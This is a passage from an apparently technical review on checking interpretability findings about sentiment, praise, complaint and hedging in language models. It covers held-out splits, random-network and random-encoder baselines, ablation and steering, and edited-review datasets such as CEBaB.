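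Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the detector on one half of the labeled data and scoring it on the other. On 100 new phrases of the same kind, the precision of the 44 detectors that matched by chance would fall to about 5%. Researchers should also use only the first half to choose the threshold and to search for any logical formula like those of Mu and Andreas, since each step gives more chances to fit the sample.

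With 10,000 labeled phrases, chance alone is unlikely to produce a strong match. A detector that fired on 800 phrases at random would catch about 40 of the 500 praise phrases, and the best of 73,728 such detectors would rarely catch more than 70. But real detectors respond to topics, products and writing styles, so if most of the praise in a sample comes from hotel reviews, the search may return a detector for hotels rather than praise. A random split won't expose this error, because both halves contain reviews of the same hotels. Putting all reviews of one product in the same half is safer, and putting each product type entirely in one half is better still.

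Another check is to shuffle the praise labels and repeat the entire search. The best score from the shuffled labels shows how well a detector can match by chance when many are searched. Shuffling only among the positive phrases keeps the link between praise and polarity intact, so the comparison accounts for both polarity and chance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a large search contributes. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, and versions whose encoder kept its random initial weights, so that only the activation thresholds and the decoder could learn. For each of a range of concepts, including sentiment, they selected the single feature whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, and trained a probe on it. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70 for the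 ordinary SAE and 0.65 for the random-encoder version, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Chance is only part of the explanation, because the random encoder still takes a trained language model's activations as input. If those activations contain information about sentiment, some random mixtures of them will too. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.70 is much less impressive against a baseline of 0.65 than against one of 0.50.

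### Untrained networks

A stricter baseline randomises the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They kept the trained word embeddings in one version and randomised them too in another. They then trained SAEs on each network's activations and had a language model describe 100 features per SAE. To score a description, they showed the language model texts with certain words marked and asked whether those words activate the feature.

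For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, though the gap was wider for small models. So a network that has learned nothing about language can contain features with good descriptions. In another control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks score well because a word like "great" normally enters as the same vector each time, and later layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a feature for that word.

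Heap and colleagues found further support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The researchers therefore claim only that an average description score cannot show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. For praise, it is therefore useful to compare the scores of trained and untrained networks on unseen wording. An untrained network may well have a feature that fires on "great", but it is unlikely to have one that also fires on "never disappoints".

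The description scores of Korznikov and colleagues need more caution. An ordinary SAE scored 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88. That constraint leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction of length 1 at the limit has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere perpendicular to the starting direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also free to learn. With the encoder frozen at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Description scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one with a random encoder, but not from one with partly random decoder directions.

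### One neuron in four corpora

Even a real pattern in a detector's top examples may come from the corpus rather than the detector. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences, taken from a question-answering dataset, began with a date and reported an event. The top sentences from novels described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each corpus on its own would have suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

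To see how common this was, pairs of annotators examined sets of ten sentences from four corpora without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, which had no expected meaning, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 randomly drawn sets), but the difference from the randomly drawn sets is large.

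Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each corpus. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so those furthest along a direction tend to resemble each other. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

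A detector's top sentences can show a different pattern in a new corpus even when the detector still responds to the same thing. An encyclopedia contains little praise, so the ten most activating sentences for a perfect praise detector would show something else there, at lower activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62%, a threshold between the two ranges would have excluded all of one corpus's examples. This is a reason to use the same threshold in both corpora instead of taking the top ten from each.

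Some relationships did hold in all four corpora. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with almost none expected by chance. "Can", "would" and "not" were among the words with the most such neurons. "Can" and "would" are sometimes hedges, but a neuron that tracks "would" in all four corpora may still be detecting the word rather than hedging.

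### A second training run

A sparse feature also depends on the training run that produced it. An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*, and a different seed can lead to different features. Korznikov and colleagues count this sensitivity to initialisation among the known problems of SAEs, citing "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

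Korznikov and colleagues' simulation shows why this is possible. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, one recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Very different sets of features can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two runs will agree. The simulated directions were active independently of one another, which is simpler than real text. If the result holds for real text, features for rare categories such as hedged complaints would be the least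 trustworthy.

To test stability, researchers can train a second SAE with a different seed and find the feature whose firing set overlaps most with that of the original feature. They should then score this counterpart against the category, using phrases that they didn't use to select either feature. They should also compare groups of features, because if one run splits praise into four features and the other into six, no single feature may recur even though the groups cover the same phrases. Recurrence makes it more likely that a feature reflects the language model and not one run of the SAE. It doesn't rule out a match caused by vocabulary, since a feature for "great" could also recur.

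### Written descriptions

Researchers often describe a detector in words and then have a language model judge the description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested such descriptions on new phrases. The descriptions came from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labeled about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by predicting activations from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%.

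For each neuron, Huang and colleagues had a language model write 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether that text fit the description. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and 50% of the text that activated them fit the descriptions. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of how this report uses the terms.) The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

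They counted any activation above zero as firing. This probably makes the 50% figure look worse, because GPT-4 had based its descriptions on strong activations. A higher threshold might exclude much of the unrelated text, but it couldn't improve the 64% figure, because a neuron that stays at zero on a phrase would still miss it.

GPT-4's own scores did not help identify these errors. Their correlation with F1 across the 300 neurons was −0.1, although all the scores were above 0.8, and so narrow a range tends to weaken any correlation. GPT-4 had scored each description on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". This error shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the error goes undetected 99.5% of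 the time.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on groups of neurons with similar descriptions. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 of these neurons, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. With that many neurons, choosing them by description adds very little.

GPT-2 XL is an old model, and research has largely moved from neurons to sparse features. Tian and colleagues reported more favourable results for sparse features in 2025, but their test was easier than Huang's because the new texts imitated known activating examples and did not have to follow from the description alone. The score of 0.90 that Korznikov and colleagues report for ordinary SAEs is also not comparable with 0.56, because their test mixed 50 activating texts with 50 random ones, and random text is seldom close to the category. On such a test, "positive words" could pass as a description of a praise detector.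 Feldhus and Kopf describe newer tests with distractors, which are closer to what is needed for phrase categories, but they note that no standard benchmark exists for written descriptions.

### An order for the checks

The checks are ordered from least to most effort, except that the split must come first. A detector that fails the second or third check may still be worth naming, for example as "positive" or "the word 'great'".

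1. Set aside half of the labeled phrases before looking at any detector, with all reviews of a product in the same half. Choose the detector and its threshold on one half and report the score on the other.
2. Score the match within each polarity, and compare phrases of similar strength.
3. Remove the words that the top examples share. Test the detector on category phrases without them and on other phrases that contain them. For a probe, add a control task and a baseline that uses only word embeddings.
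4. Repeat the search with shuffled labels, then with an untrained network, and for sparse features also with a random encoder. The match has to beat the best score from each.
5. Keep the threshold fixed and score the detector on another kind of text, such as restaurant reviews after phone reviews.
6. Train again with a different seed and look for the same detector, or the same group.
7. Give the written description to people who have not seen the top examples, and have them predict which new phrases will make the detector fire. Include phrases that narrowly miss the category.

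## Testing whether the prediction depends on the detector

A detector can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare the problem to ice cream and sunburn, which both become more common in hot weather although ice cream does not cause sunburn. The same could happen in a sentiment model if angry customers both complain and use insults. If one layer contained a complaint detector and an insult detector, and the output layer relied only on the insult detector, the complaint detector would still be active mostly on reviews that the model labels negative. To find out whether the model uses the complaint detector, researchers have to change something and run the model again.

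### Ablation, steering and text edits

*Ablation* removes a detector's contribution while leaving the rest of the network as it was. For a CNN filter, one sets the pooled value to zero, as Jacovi and colleagues did with values below a filter's threshold. For a sparse feature, one sets its activation $z_j$ to zero, which subtracts $z_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the reconstruction, where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction. For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses

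$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot \mathbf{d}\big)\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over a sample of texts. Every text then has the same, average value along $\mathbf{d}$, and everything perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$ stays the same.

*Steering* adds the direction instead:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\Delta\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance along $\mathbf{d}$ between two groups of texts, such as complaints and other phrases. The strength $\alpha$ scales the shift, so $\alpha=1$ moves the text by $\Delta$.

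A *text edit* changes the input's category and keeps the rest the same. For example, removing the hedge from "the battery seems to die by noon" gives "the battery dies by noon". If the prediction changes, it depends on the hedge, but the edit doesn't show which detector is responsible. Ablating a detector can show that the prediction depends on it, but not that the detector stands for hedging.

Steering and ablation can also give different results. Srivastav studied what determines which language small language models write in. In a 24-layer Qwen model answering Chinese prompts, steering towards English worked in the middle layers, but ablating the language direction in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 0.890. Ablating it in the last layer reduced the share to 0.176. Steering with a direction can therefore change the output at a layer where the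 model doesn't need that direction, perhaps because later layers can recover the same information from elsewhere.

### Measuring the change in the prediction

The *label-flip rate* is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. The *total variation distance* (TVD) measures how far the label probabilities move. If $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of label $k$ before and after the intervention, then

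$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-p'_k| .$$

With two labels, the TVD is the absolute change in the probability of "positive". A drop from 0.95 to 0.60 gives a TVD of 0.35 without flipping the predicted label, while a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 flips it with a TVD of 0.04. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many texts are close to the decision boundary. A change in accuracy is less informative than either measure. If ablation makes 30 correct predictions wrong and 30 wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same despite 60 flips.

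*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *global* effects, averaged over all texts, from *conditional* effects, averaged only over texts on which the detector is active. Suppose a detector is active in 50 of 1,000 reviews and ablating it flips the prediction for 10 of them. The conditional flip rate is 20%, but the global rate is 1%. If a detector were active in all 1,000 reviews and ablating it flipped 10 predictions, the global rate would be the same.

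The global rate better measures how much the model relies on a feature overall. The conditional rate is more useful for explaining a single review in which the feature is active, but it is less certain for rare features. With 10 flips in 50 reviews, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Separating the two rates is also more useful for sparse features than for directions, because nearly every text has some value along a direction and is therefore affected by ablating it.

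### Training concepts to have an effect

Zhao and colleagues train their method, HI-Concept, to find concepts whose ablation changes the model's predictions. The method learns a set of concept vectors, scores a text on each one, and uses a small network to rebuild the model's activations from the scores. During training, it sets randomly chosen concepts to zero, and one term of the objective rewards large changes in the label probabilities. HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that can be used to recover the model's predictions but does not reward the effect of removing them.

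They compared the two methods on a BERT classifier for IMDB movie reviews, measuring how often predictions made from the rebuilt activations matched BERT's own. Removing one ConceptSHAP concept changed this share by 0.06 percentage points on average, compared with 9.47 for HI-Concept. The difference is large, but HI-Concept was trained to increase nearly the same quantity that the test measures. This training included the network that rebuilds the activations, so some of the effect could come from that network and not from how BERT uses the concept.

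Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, adds two components to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The first is a classifier, trained together with the SAE, that uses only some of the SAE's features to reproduce the language model's predicted labels. This encourages the SAE to encode the information that matters for the decision in those features. The second is a penalty on features that are active in more than 10% of the texts in a training batch.

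They compared ClassifSAE with HI-Concept, ConceptSHAP, a plain SAE and independent component analysis (ICA), which splits activations into statistically independent parts. Each method extracted 20 concepts from a late layer of seven language models. The four datasets covered news topics, IMDB reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. The table averages results over the datasets for the two methods with the strongest effects overall. Flip rates are conditional. Coherence measures how similar the texts that activate a concept are to one another, relative to the dataset's average.

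| Model | HI-Concept, flips | ClassifSAE, flips | HI-Concept, coherence | ClassifSAE, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.7% | 9.9% | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 33.8% | 14.0% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.8% | 14.5% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J | 26.2% | 12.0% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.4% | 11.3% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 17.6% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

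HI-Concept flips more predictions than ClassifSAE on six of the seven models, but ClassifSAE's concepts are more coherent on all seven. On Llama, ClassifSAE flips more predictions only when the rate is limited to texts where the concept is active. HI-Concept's concepts were active on about 61% of texts for that model, and ClassifSAE's on about 10%. Multiplying flip rates by activation rates within each dataset gives approximate flip rates across all texts of 4% for HI-Concept and 2% for ClassifSAE. The same calculation for BERT gives about 11% and 1%.

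The joint classifier adds little to the flip rate on the two largest models, where the plain SAE reached 11.6% (Mistral) and 16.0% (Llama). It does seem to preserve more of the information the model uses for its predictions. Replacing Llama's activations with ClassifSAE's reconstruction kept 96% of the predictions, compared with 89% for the plain SAE. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1B and news topics, adding the joint classifier increased the TVD, and the activation penalty improved coherence.

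On IMDB alone, the flip rates vary so much across models that neither method is clearly better. HI-Concept's flip rate was 38.5% on BERT, 59.3% on GPT-J and 0.5% on Llama, while ClassifSAE's was 4.8%, 2.1% and 22.3%. Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of this variation may be due to randomness in training.

### Does coherence undervalue hedging?

Le Bail and colleagues measure a concept's coherence by using a separate language model to convert each text that activates the concept into a vector, then averaging the similarity of every pair. Texts about the same subject tend to have similar vectors. "The battery might be a problem" and "this might be her best novel" share a hedge but little else, so a perfect hedge detector would probably get a low score. A detector for battery life would score higher even if it activated on praise, complaints and neutral facts.

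The results fit this concern. On news topics, where subject matter largely determines the label, ClassifSAE scored 0.157 for BERT and HI-Concept 0.111, before any adjustment for the dataset's average. On IMDB, every method scored between 0.29 and 0.32 on every model. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE was more coherent for every model and dataset, but in their own results HI-Concept scored slightly higher on IMDB for BERT, DeBERTa and Pythia-410M.

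IMDB reviews average 234 words, and most presumably contain several kinds of phrase, so the similarity of whole reviews is very weak evidence about phrase categories. Phrases labeled as praise, complaint or hedging, on a range of topics, would make a better test.

A coherent, influential concept can also be unrelated to meaning. Pythia-1B labeled a news report about a basketball game as world news instead of sports. One of ClassifSAE's concepts for world news was highly active on the report, and the news agency tag "(AFP) AFP" contributed most to that activation. Le Bail and colleagues attribute the error to this concept. They identified which words activated it, but do not report ablating it for this text.

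### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in 2018 as a way to measure a model's sensitivity to a concept that people have chosen. Researchers train a linear probe on examples with and without the concept. The vector $v_C$ is the direction in which that probe becomes most confident that the concept is present. In the version tested by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, the sensitivity of label $k$ on a text $x$ is

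$$S_k(x)=\nabla \mathcal{N}_k(\phi(x))\cdot v_C ,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the activation and $\mathcal{N}_k$ computes the probability of label $k$ from it. This is the rate at which the probability would change if one started to steer along $v_C$.

A prediction's sensitivity to a small change in a concept can be very different from the effect of removing the concept. Suppose the positive label's logit is 6 higher than the negative label's, so its probability is about 0.998, and praise contributes 8 to that difference. A small push along the praise direction barely changes the probability, because it is already near 1. If the push raises the logit difference at a rate of 1, the probability rises at a rate of about 0.0025. Ablating the praise would reduce the difference to −2 and the probability to about 0.12.

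The vector can also pick up polarity if most of the praise examples come from positive reviews and most of the other examples come from negative ones. Taking both sets from positive reviews reduces this problem, as it does when scoring a match. One can also subtract the part of $v_C$ that lies along the polarity direction and check whether any sensitivity remains.

### Edited restaurant reviews

To test whether such methods predict what happens when a text changes, Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers edit restaurant reviews. They started with 2,299 reviews and ended with 15,089 texts, including the originals. Each edit was meant to change what the review said about food, service, ambiance or noise, and leave the rest alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people labeled each text's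 aspects and another five gave it a star rating. The majority label matched the edit's goal in 99% of cases.

The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranked the aspects in the same order as people did, but it reacted much more strongly to service and ambiance.

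Abraham and colleagues then compared explanation methods by how well they predicted the effect of each edit on the model. A simple baseline did best overall. It found another real review with the desired aspect labels and took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Concept activation vectors and ConceptSHAP did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, they had no information about which way the aspect would change. A method that repeatedly removes linear traces of a concept from the activations matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the effect, but not its size.

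The models in these experiments are now old, but *MCCE* (2024) still describes CEBaB as the only dataset its authors knew of with human-verified edits of this kind. CEBaB is less suited to testing phrase categories, because turning praise for the food into a complaint also changes polarity. A test of hedging would need new pairs in which the judgement stays the same. It would also need smaller edits, since CEBaB's workers often had to rewrite much of a review to make the intended change.

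A successor, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), replaces human editors with a language model. The researchers first specify which concepts influence which others. In their dataset of job applications, for example, gender affects a candidate's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. They then change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the new text with the same outline and fictional author as the original. The other two datasets are about diseases and workplace violence, so none of the three concerns sentiment.

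Toker and colleagues measured how often different methods correctly ranked the effects of two changes to the same text. On the disease data, LEACE, which erases linear traces of a concept from the activations, was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Another method, which used a model fine-tuned for the task to match each text with a similar one from a set of other generated texts, was right 75% of the time. They tested LEACE only on this dataset, but the result is a reason not to assume that the effect of an ablation predicts the effect of an edit.

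The results also depend on which edit is treated as correct. Edits written by language models did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on Toker and colleagues' data. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating CEBaB's human editors, whereas their own data requires the text to reflect all the consequences of a change. The correct edit is also uncertain for hedging. One can delete "might" from "the battery might be a problem", but a customer who was sure of the fault might also have chosen a stronger word than "problem".

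*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests an intervention on a learned part of a model's activations against CEBaB's edited reviews. A similar test for a single detector would run the model on the original text, replacing only that detector's activation with its value from the edited text. If the full edit changes the predicted probability by 0.20 and this replacement changes it by 0.05, the detector accounts for roughly a quarter of the effect.

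### Redundant detectors

Ablating one detector can make a category look unimportant when several detectors respond to it. Suppose two complaint detectors each add 2 to the negative label's lead, and the rest of the review subtracts 1. The lead is 3, which gives a negative probability of 0.95. Removing one detector lowers the probability to 0.73 and leaves the label unchanged, while removing both lowers it to 0.27 and changes the label to positive. If a later layer used only the larger of two equal activations, removing one would not change the probability at all.

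On IMDB, Le Bail and colleagues rebuilt the activations of DeBERTa, Pythia-410M and GPT-J from ConceptSHAP's 20 concepts and kept more than 99% of the predictions. Removing any one concept flipped 0.00% of predictions on average. The rebuilt activations depend on nothing in the text except the concepts, so the concepts together must contain the information needed for the predictions. Redundancy among the concepts explains these low effects better than mere correlation with the prediction, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret such effects.

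Le Bail and colleagues also ablated concepts in groups, using Pythia-1B and news topics. They assigned each concept to the label on which it was most active, then removed 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of a label's concepts. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. With the plain SAE, accuracy fell less at first, but removing all of a label's concepts lowered it about as much as with ClassifSAE. To test whether a model uses complaint, one should therefore ablate all the matched detectors together as well as one at a time.

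### Side effects of ablation and steering

Because of superposition, some concepts' directions overlap. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that intervening on one concept then affects others. Suppose the complaint direction is $(1,0)$ and the negative polarity direction is $(0.6,0.8)$. "What an ugly phone" is negative but isn't a complaint, so its activation might be $(0.6,0.8)$. Projecting out the complaint direction leaves $(0,0.8)$, whose component along the polarity direction is 0.64 instead of 1, so the phrase loses 36% of its negativity.

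A simple control is to run the same ablation on negative texts without complaints. If predictions for these texts change about as much as predictions for complaints, the test has measured the importance of negativity. Setting a sparse feature to zero avoids this problem because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. Zeroing the feature can still remove more than the category, since the feature's direction may include a component for something else, as in Chanin and colleagues' example of the "short" feature.

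Another problem with steering is that its effect differs between texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some questions. Braun found steering more reliable when the differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering direction.

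Gao and colleagues doubt that such measures can predict the result for an individual text. They argue that the outcome depends on which other concepts the text contains, which cannot be inferred from a steering vector's alignment with the target. An average can hide this variation between texts. If steering raises the positive probability by 0.30 for 70 reviews and lowers it by 0.20 for 30, the mean effect is +0.15, even though 30 of the 100 reviews moved the wrong way. Researchers should report that share along with the mean.

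### Random directions of equal size

Any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its output. Srivastav therefore compared the language direction with random directions, scaled so that both changed the activations by the same amount. At layer 18 of the Qwen model, steering English prompts towards Chinese with the language direction produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random directions. The difference was smaller in a small Llama model, where random directions also caused some language switching in the late layers.

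This control matters even more for a sentiment model. A random push is unlikely to make a model write Chinese, but it could easily change the prediction for a borderline review from positive to negative. For ablation, the random change must also be the same size as the change being tested. Projecting out a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions removes, on average, only 1/2,048 of the activation's squared length, so almost any meaningful direction would look important by comparison. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of emotion directions by matching the size of the random components they removed.

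Even a random direction of the right size is a lenient comparison, because it is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses. A stricter comparison is a detector for something else with a similar activation rate and the same polarity. For a complaint detector, this could be an insult detector. Text edits also need a comparison, such as replacing "by noon" with "by midday", to show how much the prediction changes when new wording leaves the category the same.

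Hedging allows a more specific test, because it should affect praise and complaints in opposite ways. Suppose ablating a hedge detector raises the predicted probability of a positive label from 0.80 to 0.90 for hedged praise and lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 for hedged complaints. The TVD is 0.10 for every phrase, but the average change in probability over equal numbers of both is zero, which would wrongly suggest that hedging has no effect on the model's predictions. Ablating a polarity detector should instead weaken both predictions, moving each towards 0.50.

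## What language models represent of polarity, emotion, praise, complaint and hedging

Researchers have tested polarity more thoroughly than emotion, praise, complaint or hedging. They have found detectors for polarity in several language models, compared them with labels, and changed their activations to see how the output changes. There is less evidence for emotion. Most of the work on praise and hedging is about what a model writes, but a sentiment model has to recognise them in what it reads.

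### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit while trying to explain why classifiers trained on the 4,096 units of their network needed surprisingly few labeled reviews. They looked at the classifiers' weights and found that one unit mattered far more than the rest. Its activations at the end of IMDB reviews formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Within a review, its activation rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage the network was processing.

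The 92.30% accuracy from a threshold on this unit shows that polarity can be read from a single unit. It is weaker evidence that the unit is specialised, because the test included only positive and negative reviews and so doesn't show how the unit responds to neutral text. The network also learned only from Amazon product reviews. On Yelp reviews, classifiers that used all its units stopped improving much after about ten labeled examples. With the full dataset they reached 95.22%, slightly less than a linear classifier based on n-grams (95.64%). Radford and colleagues suggest that the network is insensitive to things like atmosphere and location, which matter for restaurants and hotels but not for products.

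Fixing the unit's value showed that the network uses it to generate text, but this only partly controlled the sentiment. With the unit at −1, the samples still included "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". The experiment also doesn't show that the network needs the unit, since steering a unit can change the output even when ablating it has no effect. The accuracy of 92.88% for all 4,096 units includes the sentiment unit, so it doesn't show how much information about polarity the other 4,095 contain.

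### One direction for polarity

The main study of polarity in transformers is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) presented a version of it at a workshop as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. The researchers filled a template about a movie with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the model's activations at the adjective. They then used five methods to look for a direction that separates the two groups. Four use only the activations, for example by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the direction along which changing the activations most affects the model's answer.

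In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. To check what the directions respond to, the researchers projected words from ordinary web text onto each one and had GPT-4 label the words with the top and bottom 0.1% of activations. Between 78% and 89% of these words fell on the side that matched GPT-4's label, depending on the method. Words in the middle of the range were mostly neutral. These results provide little evidence about recall, and people checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.

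A list of positive and negative words could also do well on that test, but it would fail on negated words. The researchers wrote 27 examples like "You never fail" and compared the activation at the negated word between an early and a late layer of GPT-2 small. The activation crossed the average in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method. "Fail" starts out negative and becomes positive once the model has taken "never" into account. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the later layers represent the polarity of the phrase, not only of the word.

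The researchers then tested whether the direction affects the predictions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They paired positive texts with negative ones and replaced the activation along the direction with its value from the other text, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer at each method's best layer.

| How the direction was found | Template sentences | Real movie-review phrases |
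|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five methods did much worse on real phrases than on templates. DAS was about three times as effective as the next-best method on real phrases. Part of its advantage comes from its training, which rewarded it for changing the answer. But that training used only templates, so its result on real phrases is still good evidence that the model uses the direction DAS found. Allowing DAS to change more than one dimension didn't help. On real phrases, it reversed 49.0% of the answers with two dimensions and 39.4% with three.

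It remains unclear whether the model has one detector for polarity or separate ones for positive and negative sentiment. The researchers also found a direction $x$ for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If $y$ is the polarity direction, then $x+y$ can serve as a detector for positive words and $x-y$ as one for negative words. Both descriptions cover the same two dimensions, so measuring projections can't distinguish between them. They also suspect that the polarity direction would split into more specific ones on closer study.

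### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model depends on the polarity direction by ablating it. They used movie reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Ablating the direction at every position reduced accuracy to 62%. Ablating it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, almost half the drop from ablating it everywhere, although commas have no polarity of their own.

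The 2023 paper reports the same drops for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. As a control, the researchers ablated random directions, which changed the results by less than 1%, but this control is lenient. In a better comparison, they replaced each comma's entire activation with the average for commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points, barely more than the 18 points from removing the polarity direction alone, so most of what the model gets from commas in this task seems to be polarity.

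A probable reason is that these models read from left to right, so the activation at a word can't contain anything about later words. The comma is the first position at which a clause is complete. To test how much the model relies on the clause's words and how much on the comma, the researchers wrote short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping the information from the whole clause, comma included, reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas by 37%.

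Punctuation mattered more when the question came later. The full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the words before it when the question came soon after the sentence about parties, and 1.15 times their effect when 22 tokens (words or word fragments) of irrelevant text came in between.

In "great screen, but the battery might be a problem", a praise detector might be most active on the comma after "screen". An annotator who labels word by word would call that comma neutral and count the activation as a false positive. Scoring whole clauses, including the punctuation that follows them, is therefore safer. An ablation limited to the words "great screen" could also miss much of the effect, because the model may get the polarity from the comma.

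### Tone and audience

A direction based on averages captures what positive texts have in common but leaves out the many other ways a single text can differ from the average. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied these differences. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 3,536 texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. The model described a good and a bad outcome of each event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). For each pair of texts that differed only in outcome, the researchers subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one.

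In each version of Llama, Mistral and Gemma tested, the average difference over one set of events pointed in nearly the same direction as the average over new events, with a median cosine similarity between 0.953 and 0.975. But this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

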